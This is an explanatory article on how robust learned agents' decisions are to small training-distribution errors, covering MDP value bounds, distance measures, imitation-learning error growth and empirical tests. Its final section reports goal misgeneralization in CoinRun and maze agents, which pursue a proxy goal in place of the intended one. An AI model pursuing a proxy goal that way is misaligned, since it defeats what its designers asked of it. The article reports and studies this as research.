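# Robustness of learned agents' choices to small errors in their training distribution

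## What does it mean for a training distribution to be slightly wrong?

A learned agent is a program or robot that chooses its actions by a rule learned from experience rather than written by an engineer. The experience may come from a simulator, logs of earlier behaviour, or trial and error in the world. The training distribution describes how often each situation comes up in that experience and how often each action leads to each of its possible results. The deployment distribution describes the same frequencies once the agent is in use, and the two never match exactly. For example, a delivery robot trained on dry pavements may be used in a town with a little more rain. Such a mismatch often makes no difference, but sometimes it changes which action is best or raises a risk above the level the designers had accepted. Robustness researchers study how large the mismatch can grow before a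 guarantee about the agent fails.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description of such an agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward (a number the agent receives at each step), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

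A policy is the agent's rule for turning observations into an action or a probability distribution over actions. Its value in a state is the average total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, that the agent collects by following it from there. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), indicates how far ahead rewards still matter: 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Other problems stop after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and need no discounting.

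*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small process of this kind. An agent walks along a row of cells, may slip at each step with probability p, and earns 1 if it reaches the far end. It must take five steps without slipping, so walking is worth (1 − p)⁵. Adding a second route gives the agent a decision. For example, a robot could either cross a bridge of five planks or take a detour over dry land that earns 0.9 for certain. It slips on each plank independently with probability p. A slip ends the trip with nothing, and a completed crossing earns 1. In training p was 2%, which makes crossing worth 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so a policy that maximises value takes the bridge, by a margin of 0.004.

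### Where the errors come from

Suppose engineers estimated the 2% slip rate by sending the robot over 500 planks and counting ten slips. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the simplest model-based method, which records such frequencies for every state and action and then plans as though they were exact. Yet if the real rate were 3%, 500 trials would still produce ten slips or fewer more than one time in ten. More data reduces this error slowly. According to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020), if there are d possible outcomes, a number of samples proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the probability of every event to within ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. With infinitely many possible outcomes, no sample size is enough for every distribution.

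Simulators introduce errors that more sampling cannot remove. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that no perfect simulator exists, and they give many reasons. Real friction varies with speed, and real contacts alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators use simplified contact models to save computing time. Masses and friction coefficients are hard to measure. Battery voltage drops under load, which reduces the motors' torque, and few simulators include this effect. Such errors are worse than random noise because a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the incorrect physics. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses the simulator, or a factory-set approximation, as the nominal model, which is the best available estimate of the environment. It then considers an uncertainty set of other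 possible environments around that model, with a radius that determines how large an error the set allows.

A training distribution can also be wrong because the data was collected in a biased way. An agent that learns from logs has data only on what earlier policies did, and Chen and colleagues identify the basic difficulties of this setting as limited coverage and mismatch between the logged data and the policy one wants to learn. If operators kept the robot off the bridge whenever it rained, the logs contain only dry crossings, and ten years of them would provide no more information about wet planks than one month. Contamination can produce the same wrong number even when coverage is good. A faulty sensor that records every third slip as a safe step turns a true slip rate of 3% into a measured 2%, and a person with access to the logs could do the same on purpose.

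A training distribution can also become wrong through drift, since even a perfect estimate describes the world only at the time it was made. In the bridge example, moss growing on the bridge would have this effect. Aljalbout and colleagues point to wear, material fatigue and temperature, which all alter a robot's behaviour after training.

### Which part of the problem is wrong

An error can be in the starting situations, the dynamics (what actions lead to) or the observations, and its consequences differ a good deal between the three.

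Errors in the starting situations are the mildest in principle. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in age and background while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In a Markov decision process, at least one policy is optimal from every state, and such a policy stays optimal however the starting states change, though its average return may differ. But learned policies are seldom optimal everywhere. They tend to be accurate where the training data were dense, and a shift in starting situations can send the agent to states where the data were sparse.

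An error in the dynamics changes the values themselves. If p is really 3%, crossing is worth 0.97⁵ = 0.859, and the detour is now the better route. Aljalbout and colleagues measure this dynamics gap by comparing the simulated and real distributions of next states for every state and action that occurs in reality, then averaging the differences. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between what a given policy earns in simulation and in reality. A robot that always takes the detour has no performance gap, however badly its builders misjudged the planks, because it never crosses them.

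A robot with an observation error may have a perfect model of the dynamics and still mistake a wet plank for a dry one. Software agents can make similar errors. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that call external tools, such as a search function, on a user's behalf. When the instructions came in Chinese instead of English, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. In the typical error, the model interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the tool accepted only English. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism is a clear example of an observation gap because only the wording of the task changed. The paper also describes gaps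 in actions (a command that executes late or imperfectly) and in rewards (a training score that ignores cost or delay).

### Measuring the distance

Four measures of distance recur throughout the literature. Take a single plank, with slip probability 2% in training and 3% in deployment.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.01, so for any payoff between 0 and 1 that depends only on this one step, the average payoffs under the two distributions differ by at most 0.01.

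KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. Measured from deployment to training, it is 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98), or about 0.0022. Swapping the distributions gives 0.0019, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because twice the square of the total variation distance is never more than the KL divergence. A value of 0.0022 therefore limits total variation to about 0.033. A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because the divergence from deployment to training is infinite whenever deployment gives any probability to an outcome that had none in training.

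The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It requires a way to measure distance between outcomes. If a slip drops the robot two metres, one hundredth of the probability has to move two metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.02 metres.

The density ratio is a situation's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. It is 1.5 for a slip and 0.99 for a safe step. Each situation has its own ratio, and guarantees usually depend on the largest ratio.

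These measures can disagree wildly, as four small changes show.

| Change from training to deployment | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip probability rises from 2% to 3% (two-metre drop) | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.02 m | 1.5 |
| Slip probability rises from one in a million to 1% (two-metre drop) | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.02 m | 10,000 |
| The robot always starts 1 mm to the left of its training mark | 1 | infinite | 0.001 m | infinite |
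| One run in 1,000 starts 1,000 m from the training mark | 0.001 | infinite | 1 m | infinite |

The last two rows follow examples in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002). Shifting the start by a millimetre makes no practical difference to the robot, yet total variation takes its maximum value of 1, because the two distributions have no starting point in common. Sending one run in a thousand a kilometre away gives a very small total variation but a Wasserstein distance of a full metre. The first two rows are more worrying because neither total variation nor Wasserstein distance distinguishes them, although in the second an event that testers would almost never have seen becomes ten thousand times more likely. Gibbs and Su attribute this failure to total variation depending only on the total discrepancy, not on how it is spread over individual outcomes.

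"Slightly wrong" has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure the error. A guarantee against small Wasserstein errors is useful for a robot with imprecise sensors, but may be worthless if a rare event becomes common. Some measures can be bounded using others. For instance, Wasserstein distance never exceeds total variation multiplied by the greatest distance between any two outcomes, but this bound is weak when outcomes can be far apart, such as positions across a kilometre of terrain.

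### Situations that training never produced

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of situations to which it gives any probability. A small total variation error can take an agent outside the support of its training distribution, and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example of how much reward the agent can then lose. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad state. During training it starts in the good state and never leaves. In the bad state, one of two actions gives a better chance of returning to the good state, but the better action differs between two otherwise identical worlds. Since the agent never visits the bad state in training, the two worlds produce the same data. If deployment differs from training by a total variation distance of ρ at each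 step, the agent can be sent to the bad state with probability ρ, where it has no basis for choosing between the actions. No learning algorithm that only interacts with the training environment can do well in both worlds, however long it trains.

Suppose a robot learns to cross a bridge in a simulator where every slip ends the trip. On the real bridge, one step in a hundred lands it on a ledge, from which it must climb left or right. The simulator's total variation error is only 0.01 per step, but the robot never reached the ledge in training, so its choice there is an accident of how training set the policy's parameters.

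KL divergence and the density ratio do reveal the problem here, since both are infinite. Lu and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if one considers only environments whose density ratio to the training environment stays below a fixed bound, because states that have zero probability in training then have zero probability in deployment too. This makes the problem tractable by assuming that nothing new will happen, which is reasonable in some cases but is the point in doubt in others. Making the bad state barely reachable in training doesn't help much either. If the chance of reaching it is 2⁻ᴴ in a task of H steps, the supports match, but for H = 30 the agent would see the state about once in a billion attempts. The density ratio can also grow without limit when the supports match. Liu, Fan and colleagues take training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs with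 density −log(x). The ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0, even though the KL divergence is only 0.42.

For inputs outside the support of the training distribution, it can be meaningless to ask what changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes this point about the relation between inputs and correct answers. If an input has zero probability in training, the training distribution defines no such relation from which deployment could differ, and data alone cannot supply one.

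### What counts as a sound choice

A choice learned from an imperfect training distribution can be sound in three senses. It is unchanged if the agent would have taken the same action after learning from the true distribution. It is near-optimal if it loses at most a stated amount, even if the action differs. Chi and colleagues give the standard form of near-optimality for a whole policy, which requires its value from every state to be within ε of the best attainable. Regret is the policy's shortfall against the best policy for the same environment. Finally, a choice is safe if it satisfies some constraint with a stated probability, regardless of its reward.

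Suppose the robot, trained with a slip probability of 2%, still crosses when the true probability is 3%. The best action has changed from crossing to the detour. Crossing has a regret of 0.9 − 0.859 = 0.041, so it is still near-optimal for anyone who tolerates a loss of 0.05. If the owner requires a fall in at most 10% of trips, crossing met that limit in training (9.6%) but breaks it now (14.1%). If the detour's reward were 0.8 instead, crossing would be the best action at both slip probabilities, yet still unsafe at 3%. A robot that never moves is perfectly safe but gets no reward. Neither an unchanged best action nor near-optimality implies safety, and a proof of one property can be useless to someone who needs another.

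A certificate is a proven statement about how a given policy will behave or perform under stated assumptions. One certificate for the bridge could be that if the planks slip independently, each with the same probability p of at most 3%, then crossing earns at most 0.042 less than the better route. The proof takes one line, because crossing loses value as p rises, so the worst case is p = 3%. If p is 4%, the certificate is still true but doesn't apply, because its assumption about p doesn't hold.

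For policies too complicated for such arithmetic, Schnitzer and colleagues derive certificates from trial runs. Each certificate gives, with a chosen confidence, a lower bound on the probability that a policy's average performance on a new task reaches a required level. (They call this probability "safety", using the word more broadly than for keeping a constraint.) For the five-step walk, they drew 250 slip probabilities and ran the policy 1,000 times at each. The resulting bound, at 99% confidence, was close to the true curve. The result assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and they leave other cases to future work.

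## How much damage can a small error do?

In the bridge example, an error of one percentage point in the slip probability lowers the value of crossing from 0.904 to 0.859. The loss is modest, but the trip has only five steps. Over hundreds of steps, an error of the same size can make an agent lose half or nearly all of its reward. A small error can also change which action is best, and this switch can be sudden even though the values change gradually as the error grows.

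### How errors in value build up

The basic result about values is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its usual modern form. Take two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, such as a simulator and the real world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). For every state and action, suppose that the two rewards differ by at most η and the two next-state distributions by a total variation distance of at most δ. Then the value of any fixed policy differs between the two processes by at most

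η/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

Many papers instead use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is twice the total variation distance, so their version has an extra 2 in the second denominator.

To prove the lemma, let D be the largest difference in value at any state. Differences in immediate reward contribute at most η. At most δ of the probability goes to different next states, and because values there lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this contributes at most γδ/(1 − γ). The remaining difference comes from the values of the next states and is at most γD. So D ≤ η + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

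A transition error can do much more damage than a reward error because one wrong transition can affect every later reward. With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 at every step then changes a policy's value by at most 1, whereas the lemma's bound for a transition error of 0.01 is 99.

An error bound of 99 is almost useless when the maximum possible error is 100, and with γ = 0.999 the lemma gives a bound of 9,990 when the maximum is 1,000. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) traced the excess to the recursion in the proof, which adds another δ at each step without limit, so that after 200 steps at 1% it has counted 200% of the probability as misplaced.

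Lobel and Parr's own proof tracks the overlap of the two state distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. This overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

Both processes start in the same state, so their overlap is initially 1. From any state, the two next-state distributions agree on at least a fraction 1 − δ of their probability. At least that fraction of the overlap therefore survives each step, and after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, the overlap is at least 37% after 100 steps and at least 13% after 200. The misplaced share can approach 100% but never exceed it, because each step can misplace only probability that still overlaps.

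On the overlapping part, the two rewards differ by at most η. On the rest, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one process and 0 in the other. The average rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)(1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives the tight bound:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − η)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With no reward error, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 100 − 1/0.0199, or about 50. The next table compares the two bounds for the same δ at three discount factors.

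| Discount factor | Maximum value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The old lemma is accurate when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ, so that an agent will probably meet no misplaced step within its effective horizon. When δ and 1 − γ are about equal, the old bound is about twice the tight one. Even the tight bound allows large losses at long horizons. At γ = 0.999, an error of 1% per step can remove 91% of the value.

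Lobel and Parr give a pair of processes that attains the bound, which proves that no better bound exists. In one process, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, for a total value of 100 at γ = 0.99. In the other, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit, which lowers the value to 50.3. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at each step that all rewards end. The error adds a second chance of about 1%, so the rewards last about half as long on average.

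The damage in this example depends on the fall being permanent. If the agent always climbed out on the next step, the same 1% error would reduce its value only from 100 to about 99. On the bridge, a fall is permanent but the trip is short, so by the overlap argument the change in value is at most 1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, close to the actual 0.045.

### Planning with the wrong model

The simulation lemma compares one policy's value in two environments. An agent that plans with a wrong model may also choose the wrong policy, and Lobel and Parr show that this at most doubles the bound on the loss. Let B be the bound on the error in any policy's value. The model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy by up to B and overestimate the value of the policy the agent chooses by up to B. Since the agent chooses the policy with the highest value in the model, that policy's real value is at most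 2B below the best policy's.

Both errors can occur together. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 must choose between two roads. The left road actually gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so it is worth 100. The right road gives 1 on each of its first two steps and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1.99. In the agent's model, every step on the left road has a 1% chance of ending the rewards for good. On the right road, every step after the rewards stop has a 1% chance of starting a permanent reward of 1 per step. No probability in the model is off by more than one percentage point, yet the model values the left road at 50.3 and the right road at 50.7. An agent that uses this model takes the right road and loses 98 out of 100, close to the limit 2B = 99.5.

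A planner searches an enormous number of policies for the one with the highest value in the model, and this search favours policies whose value the model overstates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They bound the worst error in value by the solution of a second learning problem, in which an agent acts in the real environment and receives the model's one-step error as its reward. The transitions this agent learns to seek out are the ones where the model most needs correcting.

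The lemma's δ is the largest error at any state and action, which nobody can measure in a large environment. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, replace it with averages over the situations that two policies visit in the model: the truly best policy and the one that is best in the model. A simulator can therefore get the physics of a ravine badly wrong if neither policy enters it. But engineers don't know either policy when they collect the data. Dann and colleagues account for this with a coverage constant, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. Their bound on the error in value grows in proportion to this constant, and it gives no guarantee if the data leave out a situation that the policy visits. Practitioners often limit the damage by keeping simulated runs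 short. Luo and colleagues mention runs of fewer than ten steps, and explain that they are kept short because the error grows quadratically.

### Errors that an agent makes for itself

Errors also build up when an agent learns by copying, even if the environment is the same in training and deployment. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, an agent learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what an expert would do. The agent causes the distribution shift itself, because one mistake takes it to a situation the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to go by and is likely to make another.

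Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the T² factor with an agent that never recovers from its first mistake. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, such an agent loses 4.9 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. Over 1,000 steps it loses 368, compared with 1. The calculation is the same as the one for overlap, because the chance that the agent is still on the expert's path after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ.

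Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then runs by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These examples join the dataset, the policy trains again on all the data, and the cycle repeats, so the agent learns what to do after its own mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method.

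DAgger's guarantee depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let u be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most uTε. If a robot drifts towards the edge of the bridge, it can step back, so u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if the robot falls into the river, it loses all the remaining reward even if the expert takes over, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

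Later results show that plain behaviour cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert never randomises and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations does not grow with the horizon. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned policies fell no further behind the expert on longer tasks. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert during training cannot improve on these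 results.

The theorem requires a learner that can represent the expert's policy exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies learners that see only part of what determines the right action and so cannot always match the expert. For these learners, behaviour cloning lost more performance as tasks grew longer, and DAgger was less affected. The paper concludes that this mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. The growth in error also depends on whether the learner shares parameters across states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that when the learner must work out each state separately, the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert.

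Small errors can do far more damage when actions are continuous, as motor torques are. The learner never matches the expert's action exactly, and each deviation can enlarge the next. If a deviation of one millimetre doubles at every step, it exceeds a metre after ten. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the expert and the learner are both simple and the setting seems benign. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) derives growth of 2ᴴ over H steps and proves that predicting the expert's actions from earlier states reduces it. Action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time, reduces the growth in this way. Neither result shows that such growth is typical, but *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*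 (2026) measured how deviations spread in trained systems and found that amplification was common.

### Why the best action can jump

For a fixed horizon, the simulation bound shrinks to zero with the error, so values change continuously with the error, but the best action can change abruptly. Xu (2025) makes this argument for errors in the reward in *The Policy Cliff*, with language models as the main application.

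Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If no reward changes by more than η, no Q-value changes by more than η/(1 − γ). Q is therefore Lipschitz continuous in the rewards, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the rewards.

The set of best actions satisfies a weaker property called upper hemicontinuity. If a sequence of reward functions converges to a limit and the same action is best under each of them, that action is also best under the limit. When there are finitely many actions, a small enough change in the reward therefore cannot make a clearly inferior action the best. The set can still shrink, because a small change can break a tie for best.

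Xu proves that ties make the choice of action discontinuous in the rewards. Suppose actions a and b are tied in state s, the policy picks a, and Q(s, b) is then raised by ε. The rewards that produce the new Q-values differ from the original rewards by at most ε(1 + γ). Under these rewards b is the only best action, so an arbitrarily small change in reward moves the policy from a to b. Randomising evenly over the tied actions does not remove the discontinuity. With m tied actions, breaking the tie changes the policy's action probabilities by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is at least one half however small the change in reward. The choice is continuous where a single action is best for the original reward and for all rewards near it.

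Xu argues that ties are common in language generation, where many wordings answer a question equally well. A slight penalty for length can then shift a model abruptly from long answers to short ones.

Xu's paper holds the dynamics fixed, but the simulation bound extends the argument to errors in transition probabilities. If no policy's value changes by more than B, the best attainable value changes by at most B. The same holds for every Q-value, since Q(s, a) is the best value attainable after taking action a in state s. Because B shrinks to zero with δ, the Q-values are continuous in the transition probabilities. Ties are just as fragile as before, since shifting a tiny amount of probability from a worse next state to a better one can make one tied action better than the other.

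The bridge has such a tie. Crossing is worth (1 − p)⁵ and the detour 0.9, so they are equal when p = 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.09%. Crossing is the better choice only when p is below this threshold, and the estimate of 2% is less than a tenth of a percentage point away from it.

### A test for an unchanged choice

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If the gap in the model is more than twice the largest error in any Q-value, the model's best action is also the best in reality.

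The best action in the model is also the best in the real environment if its modelled value exceeds that of every other action by more than 2B, where B is the largest error in any action's modelled value. Its real value is at least its modelled value minus B, and the real value of any other action is at most that action's modelled value plus B. A gap of more than 2B therefore keeps it ahead even when both errors are as unfavourable as possible. Engineers can apply this test without knowing the real environment, because they can compute the gap from the model and obtain B from the simulation bound.

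On the bridge, the gap is only 0.0039, so the test requires an error in value below 0.002. By the overlap argument, this certifies the choice to cross only up to p = 2.04%. Because the detour's value is known exactly, the range extends to 2.08%, just short of where the choice actually switches. The engineers would have to test about 108,000 planks instead of 500 to separate a slip rate of 2% from one of 2.09% by two standard errors. If the detour earned 0.8, the gap would be 0.104 and the test would certify crossing up to 3.06%, which covers the whole error from 2% to 3%.

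The test is hard to pass when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1% per step, B is 9, so the best action's value must exceed the next-best action's by more than 18 on a scale of 100. The gap is seldom that large when two actions differ only for a moment before the agent resumes its course. A choice that fails the test may still be right, because the simulation bound covers the worst possible arrangement of errors.

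By the same reasoning, a small error in value can cause only a small loss of value, even when it changes the agent's choice. If the gap in the model is g and the model's best action is not really the best, that action falls short of the real best by at most 2B − g, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that keeps choosing by the wrong model loses at most 2B in total, as before.

### Restoring continuity by randomising

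A policy can avoid abrupt switches by choosing actions at random, with better actions more likely. Entropy regularisation produces such policies by adding a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ π(a) ln π(a). Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q now includes future bonuses.

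Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than η, the action probabilities in any state change by a total variation distance of at most η/(2α(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.05. A larger α makes the policy steadier, and the bound grows without limit as α approaches zero.

With α = 0.1, a robot trained at a slip probability of 2% crosses on 51% of its trips, and one trained at 3% crosses on 40%. The probability of crossing falls smoothly, passing one half at a slip probability of 2.09%. The first robot loses only 0.002 per trip on average by randomising if p is 2%. If p is 3%, it loses 0.021, about half as much as a robot that always crosses.

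The average loss is so small because both routes are good. For a single choice among n actions, it is at most α ln n, but this limit grows with the number of actions, and some of the probability goes to bad actions. Suppose the robot can also walk into the river, which is worth nothing. With α = 0.1 it does so about once in 16,500 trips, but with α = 0.3 about once in 41. Xu makes a similar point about language models, where randomness gives some probability to subtly false statements if the reward does not penalise them enough. Continuity makes the frequencies of crossing and taking the detour change smoothly, but the robot still does one or the other on any one trip, so its action can change.

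### When a flip matters

Suppose the robot learned to cross at 2% and never reconsiders. The table shows what this costs as the true slip probability rises.

| True slip probability | Value of crossing | Better route | Regret of still crossing | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.904 | Bridge | 0 | 9.6% |
| 2.1% | 0.899 | Detour | 0.0007 | 10.1% |
| 2.5% | 0.881 | Detour | 0.019 | 11.9% |
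| 3.0% | 0.859 | Detour | 0.041 | 14.1% |
| 5.0% | 0.774 | Detour | 0.126 | 22.6% |

The best action changes between the first two rows, yet a robot that misses the change loses less than a thousandth of the reward for a successful crossing. If only value matters and the error in value is small, a flipped choice is harmless, and the engineers would waste their effort testing 108,000 planks to find out which action is better. They could also settle the choice by planning for the worst slip probability in a range around the estimate, which would make the robot take the detour.

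Small errors matter more under the owner's limit of a fall in at most 10% of trips. At 2.1%, the robot already breaks the limit, though its regret is negligible. Compliance with such a limit can change abruptly even where value changes gradually. The action itself can also matter in other ways. Xu observes that users of a language model read its output directly, so a sudden change of style or format affects them even if the reward is the same.

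A flip is also dangerous when it takes the agent somewhere its model is much less accurate. The bound 2B holds only if B covers the errors on both routes. Suppose the engineers tested the planks carefully but only guessed at the condition of the detour. A slight rise in the estimated slip rate would then send the robot from a route with a small known error to one with a large unknown error. A model can be right about the best attainable value and still lead the agent to a bad choice, because Dann and colleagues note that two environments can have the same optimal value and no near-optimal policies in common.

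Finally, a small physical change can be a large error in the sense of the simulation lemma. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes an agent that can earn 10 by walking up a treadmill against its motion, or 1 by going the other way. The agent eventually gets across if it is even slightly faster than the treadmill, but the treadmill carries it back if it is slightly slower. Suppose the agent walks at 1 metre per second and the treadmill's speed falls from 1.01 to 0.99 metres per second. After one second, the agent's position differs by only two centimetres. Yet the total variation distance is 1, as it was for the robot that started a millimetre off its mark, so the simulation bound allows a loss of any size. An agent that learned on the faster treadmill and still goes for the smaller reward now gives up 9 of the 10 it could have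 earned, if the time taken to cross does not matter.

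## Do small shifts cause failures in practice?

The bounds on lost value describe the worst case, and a real agent may do much better. To test this, researchers train a policy and then run it, without further learning, in an environment that differs from the training one in a known way. These tests have found many failures after changes that would hardly trouble a person. The size of a change also predicts the damage poorly, because a policy may be unaffected by a large change of one kind and fail after a tiny change of another.

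### A bridge moved by one cell

An early test of this kind also involves a bridge. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of artificial worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In one, called lava world, an agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single layout and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

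Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score 40, and one that stood still for the whole episode would score −100. Some of the trained agents ran straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

The agents could see the whole grid, including the lava, at every step. But they had trained on only one layout, where a fixed sequence of moves works as well as looking for the lava and steering around it. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent trained on many layouts would face a much easier test, because a moved bridge would not be new to it. As with the treadmill, a small physical change makes the total variation distance 1, so the simulation bound gives no guarantee.

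### A coin in an unfamiliar place

An agent can also fail without behaving erratically. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so memorising a route would not have helped them. When the coin was elsewhere, they generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

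Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the reward measured. Fetching the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

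A raw success rate can hide this failure by making the agent look partly robust. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with one that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The random agent got the coin 55.5% of the time because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent succeeded about 59% of the time, and even that 3.6-percentage-point lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

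Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. With a share of 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. At 2%, levels with a displaced coin are 50 times as common in the test as in training, whereas this density ratio is infinite when training includes no such levels.

Training does not always have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents then found coins anywhere, including positions that never occurred in training. In a maze game where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

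A share of 2% is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that reveal the right goal from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the games, agents with standard training kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough.

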